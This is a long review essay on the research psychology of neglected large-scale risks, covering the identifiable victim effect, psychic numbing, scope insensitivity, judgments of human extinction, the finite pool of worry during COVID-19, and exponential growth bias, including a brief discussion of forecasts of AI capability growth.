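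However, the experiment they repeated had used hypothetical contributions too. Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, reports that a review by René Bekkers and colleagues at VU Amsterdam found that the effect had failed to replicate in field experiments, which involve real donations, as well as in a registered report. Some appeals built around one child may still raise more money, perhaps because donors can see what their gift would accomplish. But there is little reason to think that people neglect a future catastrophe because its victims are unnamed.

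### The same lives in a larger disaster

The evidence on numbing is harder to interpret. In the first experiment by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, 54 students imagined that they were officials of a small developing country choosing among programs of similar cost. Two of the programs would each provide clean water to save 4,500 Rwandan refugees with cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each of these with a domestic program for roads or jobs, on a scale from −6 to +6, but never compared the two directly. They slightly favored the refugee program for the small camp (0.45) and slightly opposed the one for the large camp (−0.20).

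In the second experiment, 162 students rated the benefit of sending a plane with water-purification equipment to camps of different sizes. Each plane could keep about 1,500 people alive a day. On a scale from 0 to 8, students rated the benefit at 6.46 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. They chose to send the plane in 93% of cases when the camp was small and 59% when it was large.

Students rated the large camps lower by just as much whether those camps had almost no clean water or already had most of what they needed. This suggests they weren't thinking of the practical dangers that can be good reasons to prefer the small camp. Scarce water might cause a riot in a large, desperate crowd, or the people it saved might soon catch cholera again. Those concerns should have made students most reluctant to help large camps that had almost no clean water yet.

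In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) repeated both experiments with a total of 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. The plane experiment replicated twice. Camp size accounted for 62% of the relevant variation in one replication and 24% in the other, compared with 55% in the original. The experiment with the 4,500 refugees, which is the example writers most often use to illustrate numbing, failed to replicate three times. Each time, participants significantly preferred to save lives in the larger camp.

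Ziano and colleagues suggest that the way people compare the options may partly explain the difference. The wording of the plane experiment may also have contributed. Students read that a plane would let a small camp meet 50% of its water needs instead of 5%, and a large camp 7% instead of 5%. They then rated how much benefit the plane would bring "to this camp". Students who gave the two-point gain a low rating may have been judging how much of the camp's problem the plane would solve, rather than the value of 1,500 lives. That doesn't explain why students sent fewer planes to the large camps, unless their first answer influenced their second.

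Numbing also shrinks when the benefits are easy to compare. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked 165 other students how many lives a treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. The students considered three diseases, each on its own page, and 65% required more lives saved for the diseases that killed more people. The median requirement in this group was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year, and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. Another 28% set the same requirement for every disease, with a median of only 100 lives.

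The same students then ranked three treatments presented side by side. One would save 10,000 of 15,000 people, another 15,000 of 160,000, and the third 20,000 of 290,000. Only 16% ranked the treatments by the share of patients saved, and a majority ranked them by the number. The side-by-side layout may not fully explain this, because this time the researchers also told the students how many lives each treatment would save. Seeing both situations is also not enough by itself. The students in the plane experiment rated small and large camps within minutes of each other, and most understood that the planes would save as many lives in one as in the other. It seems to help most when the number of lives saved is prominent and the size of the disaster is less so.

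These experiments measure how people value a rescue, but psychic numbing is a claim about what people feel. *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (2022) tested feeling directly by repeating a 2011 experiment in which Cameron and Payne showed 120 people either one child from Darfur or eight. The 2011 participants felt less compassion for the eight children than for the one, but only if they expected to be asked for money. Cameron and Payne concluded that people suppress a feeling that might lead them to give something up.

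The replication used the same materials with 1,177 Americans. They felt *more* compassion for the eight children (*d* of about 0.28), whether or not they expected a request. Their hypothetical donations were also slightly higher for eight children, but not significantly. Earlier studies of compassion fade found effects ranging from medium-sized in the predicted direction to small in the opposite direction, and Meier reported in 2023 that real-world online donations contradict it. The claim that compassion falls as victims multiply is therefore doubtful.

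The claim that concern levels off as death tolls rise is much safer, though this pattern may not be a fixed feature of the mind. The British Academy describes surveys in which sensitivity to additional deaths diminished more in Japan and the United States than in India and Indonesia, where large disasters are more common. The researchers had predicted this, and they think people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they have seen in the news or in daily life. No one has seen the death toll of an extinction, so it is unclear what people would compare it with.

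### Paying for more victims

Compassion was about a quarter of a standard deviation higher when there were eight times as many children. Both compassion and the amount people say they would pay do increase with the number of people in need, but only weakly.

A reader replying to *Scope insensitivity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that in studies like the one on birds, people offer similar amounts to save very different numbers of animals partly because of the question itself. Someone who would spend $100 to save ten swans would have to spend $1 million to save 100,000 at the same rate, and she doesn't have $1 million. She may also be thinking of her fair share of a cost that everyone should bear. These are good reasons for payments not to rise in proportion to the number of victims, but they don't explain why payments barely rise at all, since many people who would pay $80 for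 2,000 birds could afford $160 for 200,000.

The replication by Majumder and colleagues has a similar problem because it limited offers to $5. Participants offered about the same for one child as for eight, which the researchers say might violate the principle that larger problems deserve more resources. But with that limit, someone who offers $3 for one child cannot offer eight times as much for eight children.

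Other results show that people respond more to scope when the question makes it easier. In a technique called unit asking, a fundraiser asks donors how much they would give to help one child, then how much they would give to help all 20. In the original study, donors who weren't asked the first question offered nearly the same amount for 20 children ($18) as for one ($15), and asking it raised donations considerably (*d* = 0.88). Data Colada's *A New Way To Increase Charitable Donations* describes two replications, which found smaller effects (0.24 and 0.48). In both, donors offered significantly more for 20 children than for one. Bekkers and colleagues also list unit asking among the findings that hold up.

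Scope insensitivity, in a moderate form, is therefore the best supported of the three claims about numbers. People usually respond somewhat more to a larger harm, but far less than proportionally, and their response depends on how a researcher presents the numbers.

### Whether extinction is worse than near-extinction

None of these experiments involves the end of humanity. Extinction differs from a famine or an epidemic in kind as well as in size, because it also prevents all later generations from existing. The philosopher Derek Parfit proposed a way to test how much weight people give that loss. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, used a version with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most participants ranked the first as best and the last as worst. Parfit's question is whether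 the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dead is bigger than the difference between 80% dead and extinction.

The answer depends on what someone thinks is lost. Let *h* be the harm of killing everyone now alive, and *F* the value of the future that extinction would prevent. Suppose that after the smaller catastrophe humanity recovers completely. Then

first step = 0.8*h*

second step = 0.2*h* + *F*

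The second step is bigger only if *F* is greater than 0.6*h*. Someone who counts only deaths should say that the first step is four times as big, and that answer doesn't require numbing or bias. Parfit expected most people to choose the first step, but he thought the second was bigger.

Schubert and colleagues put the question to 1,251 British participants and found that he was right about most people. Of those who saw only the three outcomes and ranked them in the expected order, 23% thought the second step was bigger. Other groups answered versions designed to weaken the focus on immediate deaths or to draw attention to the future. The team then repeated the study with 855 Americans and part of it with 196 Oxford students.

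| What participants considered | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophes that kill people, with no further prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Catastrophes that kill zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested |
| Catastrophes that leave people unable to have children | 47% | 29% | not tested |
| A reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% | not tested |
| A very long future, better than today in every way | 77% | 67% | 77% |

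Each percentage is the share of people who thought the step from near-extinction to extinction was bigger, counting only those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order. All the differences from the unprompted version were statistically significant except the one for infertility in the United States.

Leaving out people who gave an unexpected ranking could distort this comparison, especially as more people gave one after the reminder. But the pattern is the same if we count every British participant. The share rises from 19% without a prompt to 39% with the reminder and 67% with the ideal future.

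The researchers briefly reminded participants that humanity could have a long future if it survived, including if it recovered from a catastrophe, and that extinction would rule this out. They gave no argument that future lives matter. Since so many more people judged extinction uniquely bad after the reminder, many in the unprompted group had probably not thought about the future at all. Some participants may also have taken the reminder as a hint about what the researchers wanted to hear. The response to the ideal future is easier to defend as reasonable, because such a future gives people a reason to assign *F* a higher value.

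Participants compared outcomes that the researchers stipulated, so this result shows how people value those outcomes but not whether they underestimate the probability of extinction. Two people could agree that AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone and still disagree about how much effort to put into preventing it, because one counts only the eight billion deaths and the other also counts the generations that would have followed. Schubert and colleagues found that people who devote themselves to reducing existential risk consistently consider extinction uniquely bad. When these people call the public complacent, part of the disagreement may be about ethics, and ethical theories differ on whether it is a loss if future people never exist.

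The answers also don't show that people are indifferent. In the team's first study, 78% of 183 Americans said human extinction would be bad, and on average they agreed strongly that it needs to be prevented (6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7).

### From badness to priority

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) measured judgments of badness, probability and priority separately. About two thirds of their American participants said human extinction in the next 100 years would be bad, and about a quarter said neither good nor bad. The median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5% in the United States and 15% in China. Of the Americans asked, 92% thought humanity could do something to reduce the risk.

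With about eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, or four million a year over a century, even without counting future generations. Yet when 251 Americans ranked eight issues, they placed extinction on average below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above only transportation and car crashes.

As with the polls on climate change and AI, the results varied with the question. In another sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the "very highest priority" of governments and society. In a third sample, people weighed reducing that risk against five current issues and, on average, slightly favored reducing the risk.

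Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely human extinction this century would have to be to deserve top priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China, and 71% of the Americans gave a figure above their own estimate of the risk. These people believe extinction is too unlikely to be the top priority, so by their own standard they aren't discounting the risk.

But that standard may itself be insensitive to scope. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, researchers borrowed the idea of unit asking. Before giving their threshold for human extinction, half the participants said how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be for that risk to deserve top priority. The extra question lowered their median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, presumably because it made the difference in scale obvious. Because the threshold changed so easily,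 it is weak evidence of a considered view.

But lowering the threshold did not change people's priorities. On a scale from −3 (strongly prioritize the current issue) to +3 (strongly prioritize extinction), the average was 0.64 for those who had considered the city and 0.54 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another experiment with 568 people, a 10-to-15-minute lesson on multiplying probabilities by consequences did not raise the priority people gave to extinction either.

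The researchers conclude that people don't base their priorities mainly on the probabilities and thresholds they report. People may be failing to act on their own beliefs, or the reported numbers may be poor measures of those beliefs. Coleman and colleagues warn that estimates may depend heavily on how questions are worded and that many people struggle with probabilities. If someone says 5% but means "probably not", multiplying 5% by eight billion people gives them no good reason to put preventing extinction ahead of healthcare.

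## Panel and media studies of limited worry and attention

The Americans who ranked extinction below healthcare knew they were choosing between concerns. If people have a finite pool of worry, they also make such trade-offs without choosing to.

*Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) traces the hypothesis to a 1997 chapter by Weber, who applied it to global warming nine years later. The hypothesis builds on a 1991 article by the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, who argued that people have limited, renewable resources for coping with emotional events. That would explain why many people prefer to hear two pieces of bad news on different days. Weber extended the limit from coping with events to worrying about threats.

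In its strictest form, the hypothesis says that a person's worries about *n* threats add up to a fixed total:

*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ = *W*

If a pandemic takes up four units of worry, total worry about everything else must fall by four units. Average worry about older threats should therefore drop when a new one arrives, and it should drop most among people who worry most about the new threat. The equation doesn't determine which older worry shrinks, but supporters of the hypothesis expect worry about immediate threats to displace worry about distant ones.

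The finite pool of attention is the same idea applied to time instead of worry. Attention is certainly limited, since nobody can read about a virus and about sea levels in the same minute. It is less clear that people who follow a new threat spend less time on other threats, since they could instead spend less time on unrelated topics such as football and cooking.

### The recession of 2008

The financial crisis seemed to confirm the hypothesis that people's worry is limited. Kahn and Kotchen (2010), in *Environmental Concern and the Business Cycle*, cite Pew polls from April 2008 and October 2009. Between the two polls, the share of Americans who saw solid evidence of warming fell from 71% to 57%, and the share who thought climate change was a very serious problem fell from 44% to 35%.

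Kahn and Kotchen then compared changes within US states, which removes the effect of nationwide events. When a state's unemployment rate rose, its residents searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment", by similar amounts. Residents also became less likely to think warming was happening. In California, people in counties with rising unemployment became less likely to choose the environment as the most important issue.

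Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, describe other early support for the idea that worry is limited. Among Argentine farmers, more concern about the climate went with less concern about politics. After the 2011 earthquake and nuclear disaster in Japan, anxiety about some hazards rose while anxiety about others fell.

But the American surveys questioned different people before and after the crash. Beiser-McGrath (2022) reports in *COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern* that studies that tracked the same people typically found no effect of economic downturns. A limit on worry also doesn't obviously explain why people would start to doubt that the earth was warming. Perhaps doubt is a way to get rid of a worry, but people could also have been following politicians who had changed their position.

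### The pandemic in surveys

COVID-19 provided a better test. In early 2020, people in many countries began worrying about the same new threat within weeks, for reasons unrelated to their views on the climate. Researchers who had already surveyed people about climate change could survey them again.

Evensen and colleagues surveyed 2,777 UK residents in April 2019, and 1,858 of them answered again in June 2020, after about three months of lockdown. Four questions measured how serious they thought climate change was. Answers to three of them did not change significantly, and on the fourth, about the respondent's own family, the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale (*d* = 0.09). Respondents became slightly more convinced that climate change was real and that humans were causing it. Asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.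 When asked about the UK alone, they split almost evenly.

These questions measure belief more than worry, however.

Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022) asked people in Norway about worry directly in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a 'finite pool of worry'*. They compared the answers 7,998 people gave in January 2020 and January 2021 and found a small but significant fall in worry. Among everyone who answered in either year, the average fell from 3.48 to 3.39 on a five-point scale, or about 0.08 standard deviations.

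A finite pool of worry would produce a fall like that, and the fall should be largest among the people most worried about the virus. But in a subsample of 2,065 people who reported how much they worried about catching the virus or about a relative catching it, those who worried more had not lost more of their worry about the climate. People born in 1980 or later showed no significant fall, though they were no less worried about the virus than most older groups.

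This evidence is limited because the researchers asked only about infection. Norway had few COVID-19 deaths, and worry about catching the virus was fairly low. The correlation would not capture a Norwegian who stopped thinking about glaciers because her restaurant was failing.

*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023), which Weber herself co-wrote, tested worry and attention separately. The researchers found that as worry about COVID-19 and attention to it increased, attention to climate change decreased but worry about it did not. *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), a conference poster on the project, describes about 15,000 survey responses from six cities in the United States, Italy and China, collected between December 2019 and August 2020. The team added a sample of about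 5,000 Americans, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles.

The changes in the survey answers were tiny. In the regressions published with the preprint of *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, a thousandfold rise in daily cases was associated with a rise of roughly 0.07 points in worry about the climate and a fall of about the same size in time spent thinking about it. How much people said they discussed climate change didn't change significantly. The survey is therefore better evidence that worry didn't fall than that attention fell much. The stronger evidence on attention comes from the media.

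In the American sample, people who were one point more worried about COVID-19 were about half a point more worried about climate change, even after the researchers accounted for party and ideology. General anxiety can't be the whole explanation, because worry about COVID-19 had almost no relation to worry about illegal immigration. People who trust scientists may take both the virus and the climate more seriously. The poster also reports that when a person's worry about COVID-19 rose, their worry about the climate tended to be higher too, which fixed differences between people, such as trust in scientists, can't explain.

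Psychologists call this spread of worry from one threat to another affect generalization. Błaszczyk and Dyczek looked for it in a telephone survey of 2,014 people in Ukraine in autumn 2023. Among those who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56% were highly worried about suffering bad weather linked to climate change within three years, compared with 44% of those who reported relatively little impact.

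The researchers surveyed Ukrainians only once, so they can't show that the war caused the difference. Some respondents may also choose extreme answers on any scale, such as "10" about the war and "very worried" about the weather. Still, a strict limit on worry would predict the opposite pattern, and a war is about as severe a competing threat as anyone could study.

### The pandemic on social media

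Social media posts changed far more than survey answers did. In *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, Spisak, State and colleagues counted the links about climate change that people in the United States shared on Facebook. According to Scimex's *People stopped posting about climate change when Covid arrived*, sharing fell by 80% as Covid began to spread globally in March 2020 and rebounded briefly during the record wildfires and droughts later that year.

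Evensen and colleagues found a similar drop in the UK, where their survey had found almost no change. Tweets containing "climate" fell from 0.145% of UK tweets with a known location in the year to February 2020 to 0.064% between March and August. The share was lower in every month of the pandemic period than in any month of the year before.

Tweets containing "covid" made up only 1.5% of all tweets in those months. If they had displaced every other subject equally, the share about climate would have fallen from 0.145% to about 0.143%. Many tweets about the pandemic didn't use the word "covid", but even if the pandemic's true share were ten times higher, the climate share would have fallen only to about 0.12%. So either the pandemic displaced tweets about climate much more than tweets about ordinary subjects, or something else also reduced them, such as the lockdowns, which had stopped the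 mass marches that gave people a reason to post.

These findings concern attention, so they don't contradict the surveys. Smirnov and Hsieh (2022) challenge the surveys more directly in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, where they examined the emotions expressed in tweets about the climate. Climate tweets fell from 8 million in 2019 to 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021, as TBR News Media's *D. None of the Above* reports, although Twitter was gaining daily users. When COVID-19 cases and deaths rose, climate tweets also contained less fear, less anger and less negative sentiment overall. Smirnov and Hsieh concluded that the pandemic had reduced worry about the climate as well as attention to it.

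A later study, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), found the same result in nearly 24 million tweets from 2018 to 2022. It scored the tweets with three lexicons, which are lists of words graded for the emotions they usually express. Even after controlling for news coverage of the climate, hurricanes, wildfires and the 2020 election, it found that negative emotion declined during COVID-19 surges, most strongly in 2020 and less in each of the next two years.

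### Why the measures disagree

Climate tweets can become less anxious overall without people becoming less worried. Suppose that before the pandemic, anxious members of the public post 60 climate tweets a day and agencies announcing data post 40. When the virus arrives, half of the anxious tweeters start tweeting about it instead. That leaves 30 anxious climate tweets and 40 neutral ones, so the anxious share drops from 60% to 43%, although nobody has become less worried about the climate. This kind of shift can affect the lexicon studies because they score tweets, and the people who write them can change from day to day.

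Survey questions have the opposite limitation. A person has to think about climate change to answer "How worried are you about climate change?", so the question restores the attention that the pandemic took away. She then reports an existing attitude, perhaps one she formed years ago. A tweet or a shared link shows what was on someone's mind without a researcher asking.

The two kinds of evidence fit together if we separate how strongly a person worries when she thinks of a threat from how often she thinks of it:

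worry felt in a day = minutes spent thinking about the threat × worry per minute

Panels roughly measure how worried people are when they think about the climate, and that hardly changed. The sharp fall was in media counts, which roughly measure how much people think about it. If someone goes from thinking about the climate for ten minutes a day to four, she feels 60% less worry over the day, but she can truthfully give a pollster the same answer as before. Smirnov and Hsieh may be right that people felt less climate worry during the pandemic, but a limit on attention would explain that without any limit on worry.

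This matters for persuasion. If COVID-19 had used up people's capacity to worry, reminding them about the climate would have achieved little until the pandemic ended. If it only took their attention, as the rebound on Facebook during the wildfires suggests, a reminder could work at once.

### What a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out

The panels have the advantage of following the same people, so lasting differences between individuals can't explain the results. But nearly everyone lived through the pandemic, and there was no comparable group without one. What the researchers observe is a sum:

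observed change = effect of the pandemic + effect of everything else that changed

In the 14 months between the British surveys, there were school strikes, protests by the group Extinction Rebellion, wildfires in Australia and a new legal commitment to net-zero emissions. If those events raised concern by 0.2 points and the pandemic lowered it by 0.2, the surveys would show no change. Evensen and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they found that people who had heard of these events had not changed their view of how serious climate change is any more than others had, which makes this explanation less likely but still possible.

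Two surveys can also miss a temporary dip. A Londoner might have stopped worrying about the climate in March 2020 and started again by June. The fall in worry in the Norwegian data, meanwhile, could have had causes unrelated to the virus. Gregersen and colleagues note that by the second half of 2021, with the pandemic still going on, surveys in Norway and several other countries found record worry about climate change. That is hard to explain if COVID-19 had been taking up part of a fixed pool of worry.

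Experiments avoid the problem of timing. Gregersen and colleagues describe one by Bostrom and colleagues, in which Americans tended to support policies against whichever threat they were focusing on, COVID-19 or climate change. Bostrom's team took this as evidence for a finite pool of worry, but a shift of attention would produce the same result. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite two more experiments, with conflicting results. In one by Genschel and colleagues, Europeans who read about COVID-19 or Russian aggression supported climate policy less than those who read only about the climate. The other threats could have distracted people and lowered their support, or the climate message could have raised it. In the other experiment, Rinscheid and Koos found that the war in Ukraine did not make Germans less willing to support climate action.

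### Priorities and political agendas

The priority people gave the environment followed a different pattern from their belief and worry. Beiser-McGrath used the British Election Study, a large panel that happened to survey people in November 2019 and again in June 2020. The second survey by Evensen and colleagues also took place that June. On a scale from 0 (put the economy first) to 10 (put the environment first), people moved an average of about 0.26 points toward the economy. The share who named the climate or the environment as the most important issue fell by about one percentage point.

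That second question, like the poll that let voters name only two issues, can show a fall even if nobody cares less. The scale doesn't have this flaw, and people newly worried about their living costs moved strongly toward the economy. So in June 2020 Britons considered climate change about as serious as before but gave it somewhat lower priority. *How is political trust associated with economic and environmental policy prioritization?* reports similar declines in priority in Finland and across Europe between 2019 and 2023, during the pandemic and then the war in Ukraine and inflation.

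The evidence therefore favors a finite pool of attention over a finite pool of worry. Worry may still have a small limit, since effects below a tenth of a standard deviation are hard to separate from everything else that happened in 2020, but that limit would be too small to explain why societies neglect large dangers. New warnings probably don't reduce concern for older causes in general, despite some campaigners' fears, but only direct tests can show whether extinction warnings reduce concern about AI's present harms.

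Limited attention is a serious constraint on governments because cabinets and legislatures have limited time to meet and debate. *Did the COVID-19 Pandemic Reduce Attention to Environmental Issues?* describes how a United Nations conference declared in 1972 that the environment should dominate politics in the years to come. The economic crisis that began in 1973 then pushed it off the global agenda until the Brundtland report of 1987. The same article reports on a panel of 634 Belgian parents, whose environmental attitudes barely changed during the first months of COVID-19 and who sorted and reduced their household waste slightly more than before. Households can keep up a habit during a crisis without giving it much thought, but governments have to find time to make a new law.

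If attention is limited and worry is not, polls taken during a crisis should show steady concern about a slow danger while legislation to address that danger stalls. A minister who hears nothing from voters about it might wrongly conclude that they have stopped caring. Once the crisis eased, voters would need reminding more than persuading. Governments could also keep slow dangers from being forgotten by assigning each one to an agency with its own staff and budget, because officials whose only job is to prevent the next pandemic can keep working during a recession.

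## Studies of rapid growth, experience and habituation in pandemics and climate

An official whose only job is to prevent pandemics can still react too late if she misreads the early figures. Evidence of a danger usually arrives bit by bit, and people may misjudge it by underestimating how fast the danger is growing, relying too heavily on their own experience so far, or getting used to a change because it is slow.

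### Underestimating exponential growth

Suppose a city has 1,000 cases of a disease and the number doubles every three days. If *N*₀ is the starting number and *T* is the doubling time, the number after *t* days is

*N* = *N*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*)

If a city has 1,000 cases and the number doubles every three days, it will have 32,000 cases after fifteen days. A forecaster who sees 1,000 new cases in the first three days and adds another 1,000 for every three days after that will predict 6,000. For day thirty, he will predict 11,000, when the true number will be over a million.

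In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people the start of a steeply rising series and asked them to predict a later value by intuition. About 90% gave less than half the correct answer, and two thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, illustrate the problem with an index that goes 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 from 1971 to 1975. It multiplies by about 2.7 each year, so the best prediction for 1980 is 22,026. In general, such a series multiplies by *e*^*b* each year, where *b* sets the speed of growth. According to the model that Wagenaar and Sagaria fitted to their data, people instead multiply by

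*α* × *e*^(*βb*)

For most people, *β* was about 0.2 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph, so they took in only a small part of the growth rate. *α* was 1 or slightly higher. In the example *b* is 1, so someone with a *β* of 0.2 would predict about 400 for 1980 if *α* is 1, and about 650 if it is 1.1. Adding the last yearly increase five more times gives 613, so "people think in straight lines" is a fair summary.

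A year later, Wagenaar and Timmers reported in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* that a longer series doesn't improve people's estimates. People do better when the series is inverted so that it shrinks. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 Utrecht students shrinking series such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097, 403, where the right answer five years on is 3. About a quarter of the students answered correctly, and most of the others came much closer than people had with rising series. A shrinking series has already covered most of the distance to its final value, which leaves less to misjudge. Many rising quantities can be restated as shrinking ones. Population growth, for example, can be shown as land per person.

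Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed" and complains that researchers keep citing it without checking it. But the evidence for exponential growth bias no longer depends on that study, because other researchers have found the bias many times with different people and methods. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the protocol for a systematic review, describes the bias as well documented, even among people with advanced training in mathematics.

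During the pandemic, Schonger and Sele asked people to estimate by intuition how a disease with 974 cases would spread over 30 days. They gave some participants the daily growth rate and others the doubling time. Some questions also asked how many cases the country would avoid by slowing the spread. The table shows the results from *Intuition and exponential growth*, in which just over 100 people answered each version.

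| What participants estimated | Information they received | Correct answer | Median answer | Share biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, slow spread | 9% a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Cases, slow spread | Doubles every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% |
| Cases, fast spread | 26% a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Cases, fast spread | Doubles every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |
| Cases avoided | Slows from 26% to 9% a day | 986,330 | 8,600 | 94% |
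| Cases avoided | Doubling time rises from 3 to 8 days | 984,271 | 82,000 | 87% |

People made the largest error when estimating how many cases slowing the disease would prevent, which is the question that matters most to a government. Those who learned the growth rates thought it would prevent fewer than 9,000, when it would prevent almost a million. Someone who makes this mistake could fully accept that the disease is dangerous and still oppose early restrictions because they seem to prevent few cases.

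People who knew about the bias still showed it. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, an earlier experiment by the same researchers, found that more than 80% of those who estimated case numbers expected other participants to guess too low, and then typically guessed too low themselves.

Changing a graph's scale improves people's estimates of exponential growth more than a warning does. On a logarithmic scale, each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, found that people estimated an epidemic's growth much more accurately with this scale. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found that they extend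 straight lines accurately and with little bias, which likely explains the improvement.

### Whether correcting the error changes what people support

Underestimating growth explains complacency only if correcting the mistake makes people more willing to act. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies that tested this with Americans in the second half of March 2020, when US cases were doubling every three days.

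The first study asked participants how many cases there had been on each of the previous five days. They underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average, and conservatives did so more than liberals. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. They were aware of the epidemic, but thought it had been larger at the start of the five days and had grown more steadily than it really had.

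In the second study, half the participants first read three sentences explaining that many people make this mistake and that US cases kept doubling every three days. Their estimates curved upward more than the control group's, and they supported social distancing more (*P* = 0.019). The *P* value is the chance of getting a difference at least this large if the instructions had no effect. We can't tell from this study whether people changed their minds because they understood the growth better or because "doubling every three days" was frightening news.

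The third study is better on this point because all participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time. One group directly estimated the number of cases in fifteen days. The other first made four intermediate estimates, for dates three days apart. The second group's final estimates were 173% higher, and its members were more supportive of distancing and a lockdown (*P* = 0.024).

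Both differences in support are only just significant. If each study had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, it would produce a *P* value between 0.01 and 0.05 only about one time in five, yet both studies did. That could be luck, but it is a reason to replicate them.

In *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* (2021), Jäckle and Ettensperger repeated the third study with 124 German political science students in November 2020. They expected a weaker bias, because these students had recently taken mathematics at school and had heard politicians talk about exponential growth for months. But the bias was about as strong as in the American sample. Students who received help with the steps gave estimates 142% higher on average than those who did not.

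The effect on support was less consistent. Helped students approved more of limits on social contact (*P* = 0.037 on one test and 0.013 on another), but there was no significant difference for closing restaurants, requiring masks or teaching partly online. With four independent measures and no real effect, the chance that at least one would reach significance is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%

The sample was small, so the study could easily have missed modest effects on the other three. Jäckle and Ettensperger also reexamined the American data and suspect that 10–15% of participants answered carelessly. Careless answers raise the average in a task like this because guesses can be extremely high but can't fall below zero.

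The bias therefore replicates very well, and so does the benefit of working in steps. There is some evidence, but not much, that better arithmetic makes people support precautions.

The "correct" answers in these experiments also assume that growth continues at the same rate. Jäckle and Ettensperger told students that the United States had 25,000 confirmed infections on March 22 and 50,000 on March 25, and asked for the number on April 9. Five more doublings give 1.6 million. The real number was under half a million, because people and governments changed their behavior and growth slowed. A student who added 25,000 every three days would have predicted 175,000, which is also badly wrong but proportionally no further off than the textbook answer. People who doubt that exponential growth will continue are sometimes right, even when they miscalculate what it would produce.

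### Whether the growth error applies to AI

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI may be another case of humanity failing to understand exponential growth. It describes AI capabilities as doubling every seven months. At that rate, a system that can now complete tasks that take a person one hour would complete 32-hour tasks after five doublings, in just under three years. Someone who expected it to gain only one hour every seven months would predict six-hour tasks, and might see no urgent need for safety rules.

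That is a plausible explanation of why people might be surprised, but it is an analogy, and nobody appears to have tested it. Researchers could easily do so by showing people the length of task that successive AI systems completed, asking them to predict the next few years, and then telling half of them the doubling time to see whether their support for regulation changes.

Such a study would also need a correct answer, and for AI that is disputed. The nonprofit Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR) argued that capabilities had grown exponentially since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data instead. Such a curve looks exponential at first, but after an inflection point its growth slows and it levels off. In their fit, the inflection point had already passed. AI systems have kept improving quickly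 since then, which counts against an early leveling-off. Ge and her colleagues say they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to make a forecast of their own. Early data often fit both curves well, so someone who expects AI progress to slow may be making a judgment about technology rather than an arithmetic error.

The bias also requires people to have seen figures to extrapolate from. A voter who has never seen a chart of AI capabilities probably bases her view of AI on her experience with AI tools.

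### Learning from experience

Weber's card players took more risk when they learned the odds by turning over cards than when they read them in a chart. Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev had shown the same pattern in 2004, in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. In one of their problems, students chose between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble's expected loss is slightly larger, at 3.2 points. Among students who read the odds, 36% gambled, compared with 72% of those who learned by drawing sample outcomes on a computer for as long as they liked.

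Much of the difference comes from how little people sample. Students usually drew about seven times from each option. If an event has probability *p*, the chance of never seeing it in *n* independent draws is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.1 and *n* = 7, the chance of never seeing the large loss is 48%, so nearly half of people who sample that much would reasonably conclude that the gamble had no large loss. People who read the odds know about the loss from the start, and tend to give small stated probabilities too much weight.

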